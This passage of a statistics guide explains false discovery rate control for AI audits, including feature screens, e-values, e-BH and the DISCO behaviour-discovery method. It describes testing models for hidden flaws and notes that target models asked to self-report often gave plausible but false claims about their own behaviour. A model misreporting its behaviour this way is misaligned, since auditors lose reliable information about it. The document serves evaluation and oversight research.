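1. When Z is far from zero in either direction, the nulls move away from zero and produce more small p-values. At a cutoff of 0.00027, a null passes with about half its nominal probability if Z = 0, and with about 2.7 times that probability if Z is 2 or −2.
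2. Averaged over all values of Z, this multiple is exactly 1 at any fixed cutoff, because each null p-value is uniform. The FDP is 0.0096 times the multiple at BH's cutoff. If BH used the same cutoff for every Z, the FDR would therefore be 0.0096, as under independence.
3. The flaws make the cutoff depend on Z. At Z = 2 they are weaker, so BH finds fewer of them and its cutoff becomes much stricter. A shift in the mean has a larger relative effect further out in the tail, so the multiple rises from 2.7 to 3.5.
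4. At Z = −2 the flaws are stronger, but BH already finds most of the stronger ones at Z = 0. The cutoff therefore changes little, and the multiple falls only to 2.6, too little to offset the increase on the other side.

The same problem can arise when every correlation in the model is positive, because reversing the sign of every null statistic makes the correlations in this example positive without changing the two-sided p-values. A team therefore can't rule out the problem by checking that its features are positively correlated. If the team can state in advance that every flaw would raise the feature's activity, it can run one-sided tests instead. BH then keeps its bound as long as no true null is negatively correlated with another test.

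### The numerical certificate

Dobriban's proof has to show that an average over all values of Z is above 0.01, which it exceeds by only about 0.0004. A computer program verifies this with interval arithmetic, which stores each number as a range certain to contain the exact value and rounds the ends outwards. The program accepts an inequality only if it holds for the entire range, so rounding errors cannot affect the result.

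The program divides the values of Z between −5 and 5 into 1,000 intervals of width 0.01. For each interval, it does the following:

1. It starts just below 2.576 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01, and moves outwards in steps of 0.001. At each step it computes an upper limit for the share of p-values that pass. While this limit is below the share BH requires, BH cannot use that cutoff. This gives a largest possible p-value cutoff, w.
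2. It continues outwards until a lower limit for the share that passes is above the required share. BH's cutoff must then be at least this p-value, v.
3. Let F(v) be the probability that a null p-value is at or below v for the given Z. The FDP is at least 0.0096 × F(v)/w.
4. It multiplies this number by the probability that Z falls in the interval.

A finite number of checks is enough because the probability of passing falls steadily as the cutoff moves outwards and never falls as the statistic's mean moves away from zero. Bounds computed at the edges of a small rectangle of Z values and cutoffs therefore hold throughout it. The 1,000 results add up to 0.010417, excluding any false alarms for Z above 5 or below −5.

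Z falls between −1 and 1 in 68% of screens, and the average FDP in those screens is about 0.6%. Z exceeds 2 in only 2.3% of screens, but those screens account for 18% of the certified total. Without them, the total would be about 0.0085, below the target level.

These rare values also explain why the theorem requires a very large screen. At Z = 2, the limiting cutoff is so strict that BH flags about one test in 25,000. At Z = 3, it is below 10⁻¹⁶, whereas BH with 20,000 tests never uses a cutoff below 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a screen of ordinary size, the better evidence is Dobriban's simulation, which used 100,000 datasets at each of three sizes. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR was 0.0104 (95% interval 0.0102 to 0.0106), above the target of 0.01. With 5,000 and 10,000 tests, the intervals included the target. It is still unknown whether BH can exceed its level in a two-sided screen with only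 a few thousand tests.

### How large the excess can be

Dobriban found similarly small violations in related models and asked whether the inflation has a general limit. Lei showed in October 2026 that the FDR can exceed α by a much larger factor for every α between 0 and 1. His examples also have one common factor, and the one-sided version is easier to follow.

Almost all the tests are true nulls with a very small loading r on Z, so the correlation between two nulls is r². At Z = z, each null has mean rz. This shift multiplies the probability of passing a cutoff of c standard deviations by about exp(rcz − (rc)²/2). The multiple is close to 1 for moderate c and largest at c = z/r, where it equals exp(z²/2). The FDP is therefore highest if BH's cutoff is z/r for every positive z.

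Lei chooses the flaws so that this happens. A small group, making up a share r of the tests, has loading −1 and is just strong enough to be flagged when Z is negative. When Z is positive, this group becomes too weak to support BH's usual cutoff. A second, much smaller group has a range of greater strengths, and enough of these flaws pass at each cutoff to place BH's cutoff near z/r. In the limit, the FDP behaves as follows:

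- If Z is negative, the FDP is α.
- If Z lies between 0 and √(2 log(1/α)), the FDP is α × exp(Z²/2).
- If Z is larger, the FDP is 1.

To get the FDR, multiply these values by the normal density of Z and integrate. In the middle range, the factor exp(z²/2) cancels the same factor in the density, so every z contributes equally. The result is

FDR = α/2 + α√(log(1/α)/π) + P(Z > √(2 log(1/α))).

At α = 0.05 the three terms are 0.025, 0.049 and 0.007, which add up to 0.081.

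This method produces less inflation when the tests are two-sided. Shifting the nulls makes one tail heavier and the other lighter, so the largest multiple is only about half of exp(z²/2) when z is large. The FDP rises above α only for Z below −1, where the nulls move away from zero and the flaws move towards it. All correlations in this version are positive.

The table lists the FDR that these examples approach and upper bounds that Lei proved for every model with one common factor. These bounds are for π0 = 1 and hold for any number of tests.

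| α | Two-sided, at least | Two-sided, at most | One-sided, at least | One-sided, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0136 | 0.025 | 0.0183 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.158 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.211 | 0.152 | 0.301 |

The FDR can therefore reach at least 1.36, 1.26 and 1.21 times α at the three levels for two-sided tests, and at least 1.83, 1.62 and 1.52 times α for one-sided tests. These factors grow without limit as α approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of α bounds the FDR of BH at every level. But the growth is very slow, and at α = 0.000001 the examples reach only 1.76α for two-sided tests and 2.67α for one-sided tests.

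These values are limits in which the number of tests grows first and the loading r then shrinks to zero. They apply to screens far larger than any team would run. For example, with r = 0.3 and Z = 2, the one-sided cutoff is near 6.7 standard deviations, and BH at 0.05 flags roughly one test in four billion. The examples rule out a general guarantee that the FDR stays at or below α, or any fixed multiple of it, but they don't show that a screen of 32,768 features can reach an FDR of 0.063.

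### A ceiling for one common factor

The upper bounds in the table use the leave-one-out argument for independent tests. At any fixed value of Z, the tests are independent, so the argument applies to each value separately. For two-sided tests it runs as follows:

1. A true null contributes at most α/m times the largest value of F(t)/t for cutoffs t up to α, where F(t) is the probability that its p-value is at or below t for the given Z.
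2. Let u be the two-sided normal cutoff for α, which is 1.96 at α = 0.05. When this largest ratio is averaged over the values of Z between −u and u, the result is at most (1 − α)/2 + u/√(2π).
3. Z lies outside this range with probability α, and the FDP cannot exceed 1, so these values add at most α.

Together the three steps give

FDR ≤ α × (1 + π0 × ((1 − α)/2 + u/√(2π))).

A team that is confident its tests share only one factor can therefore run two-sided BH at level 0.0207 and guarantee an FDR of at most 5%. For one-sided tests, the level is about 0.0148. Both levels are much higher than the Benjamini-Yekutieli level, which is 0.0046 for 32,768 tests. At α = 0.05, the two-sided bound is well below the bound of 0.20 from the FDR-linking theorem.

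Lei also proved that the worst-case false discovery rate over all one-factor models is of the order α√(log(1/α)) as α approaches zero, and that his examples attain the right constant. He conjectures that the same order and constants hold for every correlation matrix, and reports that neither he nor the model GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove this after significant effort. Even a proof would not immediately give a team a usable upper bound at α = 0.05, because the conjecture covers only the limit as α approaches zero.

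The features in a real set will probably share more than one factor. Prompts differ in topic and tone as well as length, and each difference can shift a different group of features. Lei's upper bound does not cover the case of several shared factors.

### Correlations that fade with distance

In some screens each test is strongly correlated with only a few others. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, arrange the tests in a sequence and require that the correlation between two tests at distance k is, in absolute value, at most

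C / (log(k + e))^(1 + ε),

where C and ε are positive constants and e is about 2.718. This is a slow rate of decay, and the correlations may have either sign. Under this condition, they prove that the FDR of BH is at most α times a factor that does not grow with the number of tests. The result covers one-sided and two-sided tests, with flaws of any strength and in any position.

The proof is difficult because BH chooses its cutoff after seeing the data. A correlated group of nulls might produce too many small p-values at different cutoffs in different screens, and adding up the risks over all cutoffs gives a bound that grows with m. Shang and Guo split the random variation in the number of false alarms into two parts. The main part consists of the same few random quantities at every cutoff, so they need to bound it only once. The rest is small enough that its total over all cutoffs stays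 bounded.

The condition covers independent blocks of limited size, such as groups of ten probes that share prompts only within their group. It also covers measurements over time in which each value depends on the last. It does not cover tests that all have the same positive correlation with each other, or a common factor that substantially affects every test. Autoencoder features have no natural order, but BH ignores the order of the tests, so the condition only needs to hold for some ordering. No ordering satisfies it if every feature responds substantially to a common factor such as prompt length.

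The bound is too loose for most screens. For two-sided tests with ε = 1, C = 0.1, α = 0.05 and π0 = 1, the computed factor is about 14.6, so the guaranteed limit on the FDR is 0.73. For 10,000 tests, the factor H_m, which holds under any dependence, is only 9.8. The new factor is smaller than H_m only above about 1.2 million tests, or above 100 million if half of the tested behaviours are flaws. These figures also assume very weak dependence, since C = 0.1 and ε = 1 limit the correlation between even neighbouring tests to 0.06.

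The actual FDR in such models seems to be much closer to α. Shang and Guo simulated BH at α = 0.1 with all nulls true and between 4 and about a million tests. The estimated FDR stayed between 0.09 and 0.11 and did not grow with the number of tests, while their bound levelled off between 0.97 and 1, depending on the model. Because all nulls were true, the simulations included no flawed behaviours, so they could not show the mechanism behind the other counterexamples, in which flawed behaviours move the cutoff.

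Shang and Guo summarise three other results from 2026. Zhang proved that BH controls the FDR of two-sided tests for several classes of correlation matrices when all the nulls are true. For screens with flaws, Zhang bounded the FDR at order α log(1/α) if each true null is correlated with only a limited number of others. Lyu and Wang studied one-sided tests in which every null statistic equals a common factor or its negative. If the p-value of each flaw also moves in one direction as the factor rises, the FDR is at most about 1.13α for α below 1/2. Lei's examples, in which the nulls depend only slightly on the factor, approach 1.62α at α = 0.05, so a stronger common factor among the nulls does not necessarily give a higher FDR. Ghosh and Sarkar derived bounds for a given correlation matrix and a finite number of tests, which a team can use if it knows its matrix.

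### Using a known correlation matrix

A team that knows the correlation matrix can also replace BH with a rule that takes the matrix into account. Lei describes the conditional calibration method that he and Fithian published in 2022. For normal statistics, it works in outline as follows:

1. For hypothesis i, subtract from every other statistic the part that X_i predicts, which is its correlation with X_i times X_i. The remainders are independent of X_i.
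2. Hold the remainders fixed. If null i is true, X_i still has a standard normal distribution, so the team can calculate how much the null contributes to the FDR at any cutoff.
3. Adjust the cutoff for hypothesis i until this contribution is within its share of the permitted FDR, α/m.

The leave-one-out argument for BH holds all the other p-values fixed, which works only if they are independent of the null's own p-value. Holding the remainders fixed instead makes the argument work for correlated tests. One version of the method controls the FDR under any dependence and rejects every hypothesis that the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure rejects. Another rejects every hypothesis that BH rejects, but its guarantee requires PRDS.

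Knockoffs, which Enkhbayar used to screen features for sentiment, are an alternative when the tests come from a linear regression with normal errors. Lei points out that they amount to adding noise until the estimates are uncorrelated. When a few strong factors affect many tests, this noise can hide much of the signal. Knockoffs can also miss flaws when the list is short, though a later version with conditional calibration reduces this problem.

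These methods are easiest to use when the design of the screen determines the correlations. If a team compares 30 fine-tuned models with one base model, it can calculate the correlations from the sample sizes and variances. If it screens 32,768 features, it has to estimate about 537 million correlations. With 4,000 prompts, each estimate has a sampling error of around 0.016, but the guarantee assumes that the team knows the correlations exactly.

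### Choosing a level for a feature screen

In a two-sided screen of 32,768 features at α = 0.05, the FDR cannot exceed 0.55 under any normal model. Some normal models with enough tests have an FDR of almost 0.063. Nobody has found a normal model with an FDR near 0.55, and the distributions known to reach that bound are not normal. At the usual levels, it is therefore reasonable to assume that the FDR exceeds α by no more than a few tenths of α, although a larger excess has not been ruled out.

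For a single screen, the variation in the FDP matters more than this excess. In Dobriban's example, dependence raises the FDR from 0.0096 to about 0.0104, but the FDP is seven times as high at Z = 2 as at Z = 0.

A team can reduce both problems by removing the common factor before it tests. If that factor is mainly prompt length, the team can pair each deceptive request with an ordinary request of the same length and test the differences within pairs, so that length cannot shift the features together. If one unmeasured factor remains, two-sided BH at 0.0207 still guarantees an FDR of at most 5%. If the team cannot limit the number of factors, it has to run BH at 0.0046 to get the same guarantee, unless it knows the correlation matrix well enough to use conditional calibration.

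## When an agent chooses what to test

So far the team has fixed its hypotheses and sample sizes before seeing any results. An automated auditing agent instead proposes a hypothesis, runs a few queries, reads the answers and decides whether to continue, drop the hypothesis or try another. The number of tests m is therefore unknown until the search ends, and ordinary p-values are no longer valid.

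Suppose an agent tests a harmless probe in batches, computes a p-value from each new batch and stops as soon as one is at or below 0.05. The probability that it stops within ten batches is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Pooling all the answers so far doesn't fix this. If the true failure rate equals the tolerated rate, an agent that recomputes the pooled p-value after every answer and keeps testing will eventually see it fall below any cutoff. Multiplying p-values from separate batches doesn't give a valid p-value either. Two p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but two independent uniform p-values have a product that small 17% of the time.

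### Evidence as winnings from a bet

E-values avoid these problems. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one if the null is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null. For a probe with a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the agent might bet that the true rate is 10%. It then multiplies its money by 0.10/0.01 = 10 after each failure and by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, after each harmless answer. At a true rate of 1%, the expected factor is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) = 1. At lower rates it is below 1, so the agent cannot make money on average from a probe whose failure rate is within the tolerance.

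Each new factor has an expected value of at most one whatever happened before, so the product of all the factors is an e-value even if the agent chooses when to stop or changes its queries or its bet between rounds. Statisticians call the running product an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the running product for a harmless probe ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

In this example, five failures in 50 answers turn $1 into about $1,370. If the true failure rate is 10%, the agent needs about 80 answers on average to reach $40,000. Eight harmless answers in a row cost it more than half its money, so it can drop most harmless probes early. These results depend on the failure rate the agent bets on. If it had bet on 30%, the same five failures in 50 answers would have left it with only about $4.

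### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to this kind of evidence. Their e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

E_(k) ≥ m/(αk),

where E_(k) is the k-th largest e-value. It then rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. This is BH with 1/E in place of each p-value, but it controls the FDR under any dependence, without the factor H_m. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* needs only a few lines to show this:

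1. Every rejected hypothesis i has E_i ≥ m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE_i/m.
2. Each rejected true null adds 1/R to the FDP. The FDP is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of the rejected true nulls.
3. Including the true nulls that the rule did not reject can only increase this sum.
4. Each true null has an expected e-value of at most one, so the FDR is at most αm0/m = π0α.

Expected values add up whether or not the e-values are independent, which is why the proof needs no assumption about dependence.

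The proof uses only the inequality in step 1, so the bound covers every rule whose rejected e-values are all at least m/(αR). Self-consistent rules don't need the further condition that p-values required to keep the bound π0α, which makes custom selection much safer with e-values. An agent can drop duplicates, dull findings or anything else, for reasons that depend on everything it has seen. If it publishes 15 flags from 2,000 probes at α = 0.05, it only has to check that each has an e-value of at least 40,000/15, or about 2,667. The proof also gives the guarantee for a level chosen after seeing the results, because steps 2 and 3 bound FDP/α by the sum of all the true nulls' e-values divided by m. This bound does not depend on α and has an expected value of at most one.

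The worst case for e-BH differs from all the earlier ones. Suppose a model is flawless, each null's e-value is m/α with probability α/m and zero otherwise, and no two nulls have a large e-value at the same time. Each e-value then has an expected value of exactly one, and e-BH raises a false alarm with probability α. The FDR reaches its bound because every nonzero e-value exactly equals the threshold for a single rejection.

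### The price in evidence

Betting on sampled answers rarely produces such e-values, so e-BH usually stays far below its permitted FDR. With 2,000 probes and α = 0.05, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 40,000, while a hundred discoveries need 400 each. The table compares the procedures for probes with 50 answers each, a tolerated failure rate of 1% and a bet on a rate of 10%. The last three columns give the number of probes that must have at least the row's number of failures before each procedure flags them.

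| Failures in 50 answers | e-value | e-BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 321 | 523 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,370 | 30 | 48 | 6 |
| 6 | 15,100 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 166,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

BH needs the least evidence, but its guarantee at this level requires independence or positive dependence. The guarantees of e-BH and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure hold under any dependence, and e-BH needs fewer flags in every row where the two differ. If all 2,000 probes are harmless, independent and exactly at the tolerated rate, e-BH flags something in about 0.14% of screens, although its target would allow 5%. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also describes e-BH as conservative in practice, with an FDR often much lower than the target.

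Converting p-values into e-values can raise the evidence needed for a discovery even further. Madras and colleagues use the formula E = κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, an e-value of 40,000 requires a p-value of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoff for a lone discovery is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The formula is a poor choice for a screen that runs each test once. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) points out that BH and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure are special cases of e-BH that use other conversions.

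A team that knows the distribution of a null's final e-value can recover some power by boosting. e-BH only checks which of the thresholds m/(αk) an e-value reaches, so any excess over the highest threshold reached has no effect. Wang and Ramdas multiply each e-value by a factor before running e-BH. They choose the factor so that a null's e-value, after multiplication and rounding down to the nearest threshold, still has an expected value of at most one. For the probes in the table this factor is about 1.76, and e-BH then needs only 17 probes with five failures, instead of 30, to reject their nulls. But the calculation assumes exactly 50 answers per probe, and boosted e-values do not in general stay valid when the agent decides when to stop.

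### Improvements from closed testing

*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) introduced a version of e-BH that never rejects fewer hypotheses than the original and sometimes rejects more. It can reject a list of hypotheses if, for every set S that might be the set of true nulls, the share of the list that lies in S is at most α times the average e-value in S. One of these sets is the set of true nulls, so the FDR is at most α.

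For example, take two hypotheses with e-values of 30 and 10 at α = 0.05. Plain e-BH needs one e-value of 40 or two of 20, so it rejects nothing. The closed version rejects both:

- If only the first is a true null, half of the list is false, and α times its e-value is 1.5.
- If only the second is a true null, half of the list is false, and α times its e-value is exactly 0.5.
- If both are true nulls, the whole list is false, and α times the average e-value of 20 is exactly 1.

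The second hypothesis is on the list with an e-value of only 10, too low to reject it at 0.05 in a single test. Evidence against one hypothesis can also help reject another. With e-values of 36 and 0, the closed version rejects nothing, but if the second e-value rises to 4, the closed version rejects the first hypothesis.

The gain is small when flaws are rare. If one of 2,000 probes stands out and the other e-values average one, the closed version lowers the e-value that probe needs from 40,000 to about 38,000. The same principle improves the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure by more in screens with many discoveries. In *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, it raises the number of discoveries at α = 0.05 from 129 to 145 on a dataset of 4,289 p-values. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) extends the approach to BH itself, with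 a rule that is valid under PRDS.

### An unknown number of hypotheses

E-values allow early stopping on a single hypothesis, but e-BH still requires m to be fixed in advance. In the proof, the FDP is at most α/m times the sum of the null e-values. If m depends on the results, a large null e-value may coincide with a small m, and the expected value of the sum divided by m can exceed one.

An agent that stops searching at its first success can exceed the target false discovery rate α. Suppose every hypothesis it tries is a true null, and its test of the k-th hypothesis gives an e-value of k/α with probability α/k and 0 otherwise. The agent stops at the first nonzero e-value, sets m = k and flags that hypothesis, since k/α is exactly the threshold for a single discovery among k hypotheses. With at most 30 hypotheses and α = 0.05, the agent raises a false alarm with probability 0.18.

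The simple remedy is to fix an upper limit K̄ on the number of hypotheses and use it as m. The agent may then test fewer, but the unused places still raise the threshold for a discovery. With a limit of 30 and α = 0.1, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 300, even if the agent tested only ten hypotheses. If it could use the actual number, 100 would be enough.

### How DISCO hides the evidence

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method called DISCO to use the actual number. It is meant for what they call behaviour discovery, in which an algorithm sends a limited number of queries to a target model and returns a list of rejected null hypotheses. They distinguish this from searching for examples, such as a single successful jailbreak, because a behaviour is a pattern that predicts which inputs lead to which outputs.

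DISCO spends its queries in rounds:

1. A language model, the selector, returns to an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one. It sees the text of each earlier hypothesis, the number of rounds spent on it and the broad range in which its e-value lies. It does not see the exact e-value or any of the target model's answers.
2. Before the first query on a new hypothesis, another agent fixes the statistical test, its direction and the null value. Later rounds reuse them.
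3. A separate call to a language model writes new queries without access to earlier answers.
4. The target model responds, an automated judge scores the responses, and the resulting p-value becomes an e-value that multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
5. DISCO freezes a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling e_max or it has had n_max rounds.

When the queries run out, DISCO runs e-BH with m equal to the number of hypotheses it tested. The selector's choices can depend on a null's e-value only through its range. The exact e-value is therefore independent of the number of hypotheses tested, given the history of ranges, so the proof can replace that e-value with its average over nulls with the same history.

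With only two ranges, below and above e_max, the result is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H.

Here P_H is the probability that a true null reaches e_max within n_max rounds. E_A is the average final e-value of a null that never does, maximised over the number of rounds. Simulation gives both P_H and E_A. The second term treats any screen in which a null reaches the ceiling as if all its discoveries were false. For K̄ = 30, α = 0.05, three rounds, κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, the bound is 0.052. With κ = 0.2, which makes riskier bets, and a ceiling of 50, it is 0.12. Madras and colleagues lower this to 0.068 by accounting for the query budget, which is too small for three rounds on all 30 hypotheses. Showing the selector more detail can raise the bound considerably. With three ranges, κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 200, a null in the range just below the ceiling can have an average e-value of 5.3, and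 the bound rises to 0.28.

The theorem assumes that the target model does not change or remember earlier queries. It also assumes that null p-values have a known distribution. A team can ensure this by randomising the p-values if the true failure rate equals the tolerated rate, but the assumption fails for a harmless probe whose failure rate is lower. Madras and colleagues then give the weaker bound α + K̄/e_max. At α = 0.05 with 30 hypotheses (K̄), a ceiling (e_max) of 50 gives a useless bound of 0.65, while a ceiling of 3,000 would give 0.06.

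A second version of the bound uses the number of hypotheses that reached the ceiling in the run. If no true null reached it, only the remaining hypotheses can be false alarms. If nine of 15 hypotheses reach the ceiling, then with two ranges the other six have average e-values of at most one under the null, so the team can run e-BH at 15/6 = 2.5 times the target level. This has much the same effect as estimating π0. The guarantee for this version applies only if no true null reached the ceiling.

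### The experiments

Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on five tasks, with budgets of 400 to 900 queries:

- For which dishes does a model write a longer recipe in French than in English?
- On which contested topics does it answer without any hedging words?
- When does an image model draw orange cats, if the prompt names no colour?
- When does it draw people as right-handed?
- For which patterns can it complete a mirror image, and for which does it fail?

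The baselines for DISCO include five heuristic methods that use no statistical test, such as self-report, which asks the target model to describe its own behaviour, and an investigator agent that keeps a research log. These five methods were also run with e-BH as a final filter. Two further methods search in rounds like DISCO but show the selector the evidence. One runs e-BH with the fixed limit K̄, and the other flags any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 1/α = 10, with no correction for the number of tests.

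For the replications, a fresh agent was told to try to disprove each discovery. The table counts a discovery as verified if its new p-value was at most 0.05. The FDR estimates instead apply Storey's estimator to the new p-values. The target FDR was 0.1.

| Method | FDR, text | Verified per run, text | FDR, images | Verified per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
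| Self-report with e-BH | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Rounds, e-BH with fixed limit | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| Rounds, flag at e-value 10 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

DISCO found over 60% more verified behaviours than e-BH with a fixed limit. One of them was that prompts about gentle cats produce orange cats more often than prompts about angry cats do. But on the mirror-image task, both methods found only about one behaviour per run.

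Self-report often produced plausible but false claims. One claim was that a model would fail to mirror dense or fragmented patterns at least 10% of the time, but in the replication the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

The heuristic methods lost 36% of their true discoveries under e-BH, and part of that loss may be avoidable. Each proposed hypothesis got its own new queries, so the p-values should be independent once the search has ended, and ordinary BH would have been valid. With eight proposals at α = 0.1, BH flags a lone discovery if its p-value is at most 0.0125, while boosted e-BH with κ = 0.5 requires about 0.0009. The extra protection of e-BH is worth the lost discoveries when the agent tests several hypotheses on the same answers or decides when to stop.

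The uncorrected rule that flags at an e-value of 10 did about as well as DISCO. But it has no FDR guarantee, and it exceeded the target FDR in a synthetic search where real behaviours were rare. In that search, the agent looked for a few regions of a space where the success rate was above 25%. DISCO stayed within the target FDR and found more of the regions than e-BH with a fixed limit. The language-model agents probably proposed mostly real behaviours, leaving few nulls to produce false alarms. A red team testing a well-behaved model would probably face conditions closer to those of the synthetic search.

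Hiding the evidence did not seem to hurt the search. The DISCO figures average two variants. One hides the exact evidence and shows the selector only three ranges. The other shows the selector exact e-values and summaries of the answers, but uses a stricter final bound. On the text tasks, the variant with hidden evidence verified 8.9 behaviours per run and the other verified 5.3. On the image tasks, they verified 7.0 and 6.8.

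Both variants used the bound that assumes no true null reached the ceiling of 50. The estimated probability that this assumption fails averaged at most 4% for text and 2% for images. The unconditional limit on the FDR is therefore a little above 0.1, although the measured rates were far lower.

The heuristic methods with e-BH exceeded the target most clearly on the handedness task, where self-report had an estimated FDR of 0.29 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.42). Two other methods with e-BH had rates of 0.20 and 0.21 on that task, with intervals entirely above 0.1. The e-BH bound holds under any dependence, so correlation between the hypotheses cannot explain the excess. The likelier cause is that some hypotheses were worded imprecisely, which may have led to different queries in the test and the replication.

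Replication is an imperfect standard because it can miss real effects. In the recipe task, the null is that the French recipe is longer at most 10% of the time. If the true rate for some dish is 15%, a replication with 100 queries misses the effect 57% of the time. Replication can also confirm false findings. The verifying agent ran on the same language model as the discovery agent, so if that model misjudges certain images or answers, the error may appear in both stages.

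### A search with a fixed number of hypotheses

If a team can decide in advance where to look, it can let a language model write the hypotheses and still use ordinary BH. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, did this to compare a model before and after a change such as fine-tuning. Their pipeline works as follows:

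1. Group a bank of prompts into contexts by topic, and collect responses to every prompt from both models.
2. Within each context, set some prompts aside for testing. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses to the other prompts and have it write one hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and the held-out responses, without telling it which model wrote each one. It scores from 0 to 100 how well each response fits the description of one model or the other.
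4. Test whether the scores differ between the models with a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, and apply BH at 0.05 across the contexts of each prompt bank.

Each context yields one hypothesis, so the number of tests does not depend on the results. The contexts have separate prompts, which removes one source of dependence, but the same model scores them all.

Pope and colleagues first checked whether the pipeline could find known differences. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, compared it with the same model without the instruction, and ran the comparison four times per persona. Of the 35 contexts about other personas, an average of 34.6 produced a validated hypothesis. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis matched the hidden persona. But only about 65% of the contexts produced a match, and the other validated hypotheses mostly described related,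 less specific traits.

They then studied three real changes. The first model was trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the second had ten facts edited directly in its weights, and the third was trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs, with the number tested in brackets.

| Change | Persona prompts (135) | BOLD prompts (50) | TruthfulQA prompts (15) |
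|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model drifted into unrelated talk about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. A standard benchmark that scores only the model's first "Yes" or "No" had shown almost no change. The model trained to forget Harry Potter gave vaguer and less accurate completions on the BOLD prompts, which mostly concern people and other named subjects. The pipeline flagged nothing on the persona prompts, which suggests that it does not readily report differences that don't exist, but it may also have missed small real differences.

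The null hypothesis is that the scores do not differ between the models, so a correct rejection shows only that the description helps to tell them apart. Pope and colleagues caution that some clauses of a validated hypothesis may be inaccurate. One of their hypotheses attributes step-by-step reasoning, explicit ethical limits and transparency to a model. Such a description could pass because of the first trait alone, and it would still count as one true discovery when the FDR is calculated.

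The pipeline also ends with two steps that the BH guarantee does not cover. It groups validated hypotheses with similar scores and keeps a few representatives, and this kind of filtering can raise the share of false alarms. A language model then summarises the full list into themes, but the pipeline does not test these themes. Before acting on a theme, a team should state it as a separate hypothesis and test it on new prompts. In this study, generating and validating a hypothesis cost about nine cents on average.

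## Checking a custom rule before it is used

A custom rule is usually a known procedure with one or two changes, such as a looser cutoff for some probes or a final step that merges similar flags. The steps below either give a bound on the rule's FDR or show that no known bound applies.

1. Write the whole rule as a function that takes all m p-values and returns a list of flags, which is how Roquain defines a testing procedure. Filters and merging steps belong inside the function. The team has to fix anything else the function uses, such as severity ratings, before it sees any results.
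2. Ask whether the same results also influenced which hypotheses the team tested, how many it tested or when it stopped sampling. If so, none of the bounds below applies, and the team needs fresh data or e-values.
3. Ask whether it is a step-up rule with cutoffs c_k fixed in advance. If so, calculate m × c_k/k at every rank and note the largest value.
4. If the tests are independent, check how c_k/k changes with k, which may give a tighter bound. If the ratio never falls, calculate the FDR with obvious flaws for each m0. If it never rises, calculate the probability that a model without flaws gets any flag. If it does both, keep the value from step 3. A step-down or intermediate rule can use the step-up bound if the ratio never falls.
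5. For any other rule, ask whether it is self-consistent, so that every p-value on the final list is at most αR/m. Then ask whether raising a p-value can ever lengthen the list.
6. Decide what dependence is plausible, given which probes share prompts, answers or a judge, and find the bound in the table.

| Rule | Independent tests | PRDS | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up with fixed cutoffs | largest m × c_k/k | largest m × c_k/k | m × Σ (c_k − c_(k−1))/k |
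| Self-consistent, and a higher p-value never lengthens the list | α | α | αH_m |
| Self-consistent only | α + α log(1/α) | α + α log(1/α) | αH_m |

A rule that fits no row may still control the FDR. For example, Storey's rule can use cutoffs above αk/m, but it has its own proof of FDR control for independent tests. If a rule has no proof, the team can only simulate it.

### A looser cutoff for severe probes

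Suppose a colleague proposes running BH at 0.05 on 2,000 probes but tripling the cutoff for the 400 that concern severe harm. Applying step 1 shows that this description fits two different rules. One finds the largest k for which at least k probes pass, where a probe passes if its p-value is at most 0.000075k for severe harm or 0.000025k otherwise. The other runs ordinary BH, then adds every severe-harm probe with a p-value up to three times the final BH cutoff.

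The first rule is BH with weights. It divides each p-value by a weight w_i, which is 3 for severe probes and 1 for the rest, and applies BH to the results. The leave-one-out argument needs only one change. At rank k, a true null now passes with probability w_i × αk/m instead of αk/m, so it adds αw_i/m to the FDR. For independent tests with uniform null p-values,

FDR = α × (sum of the weights of the true nulls)/m.

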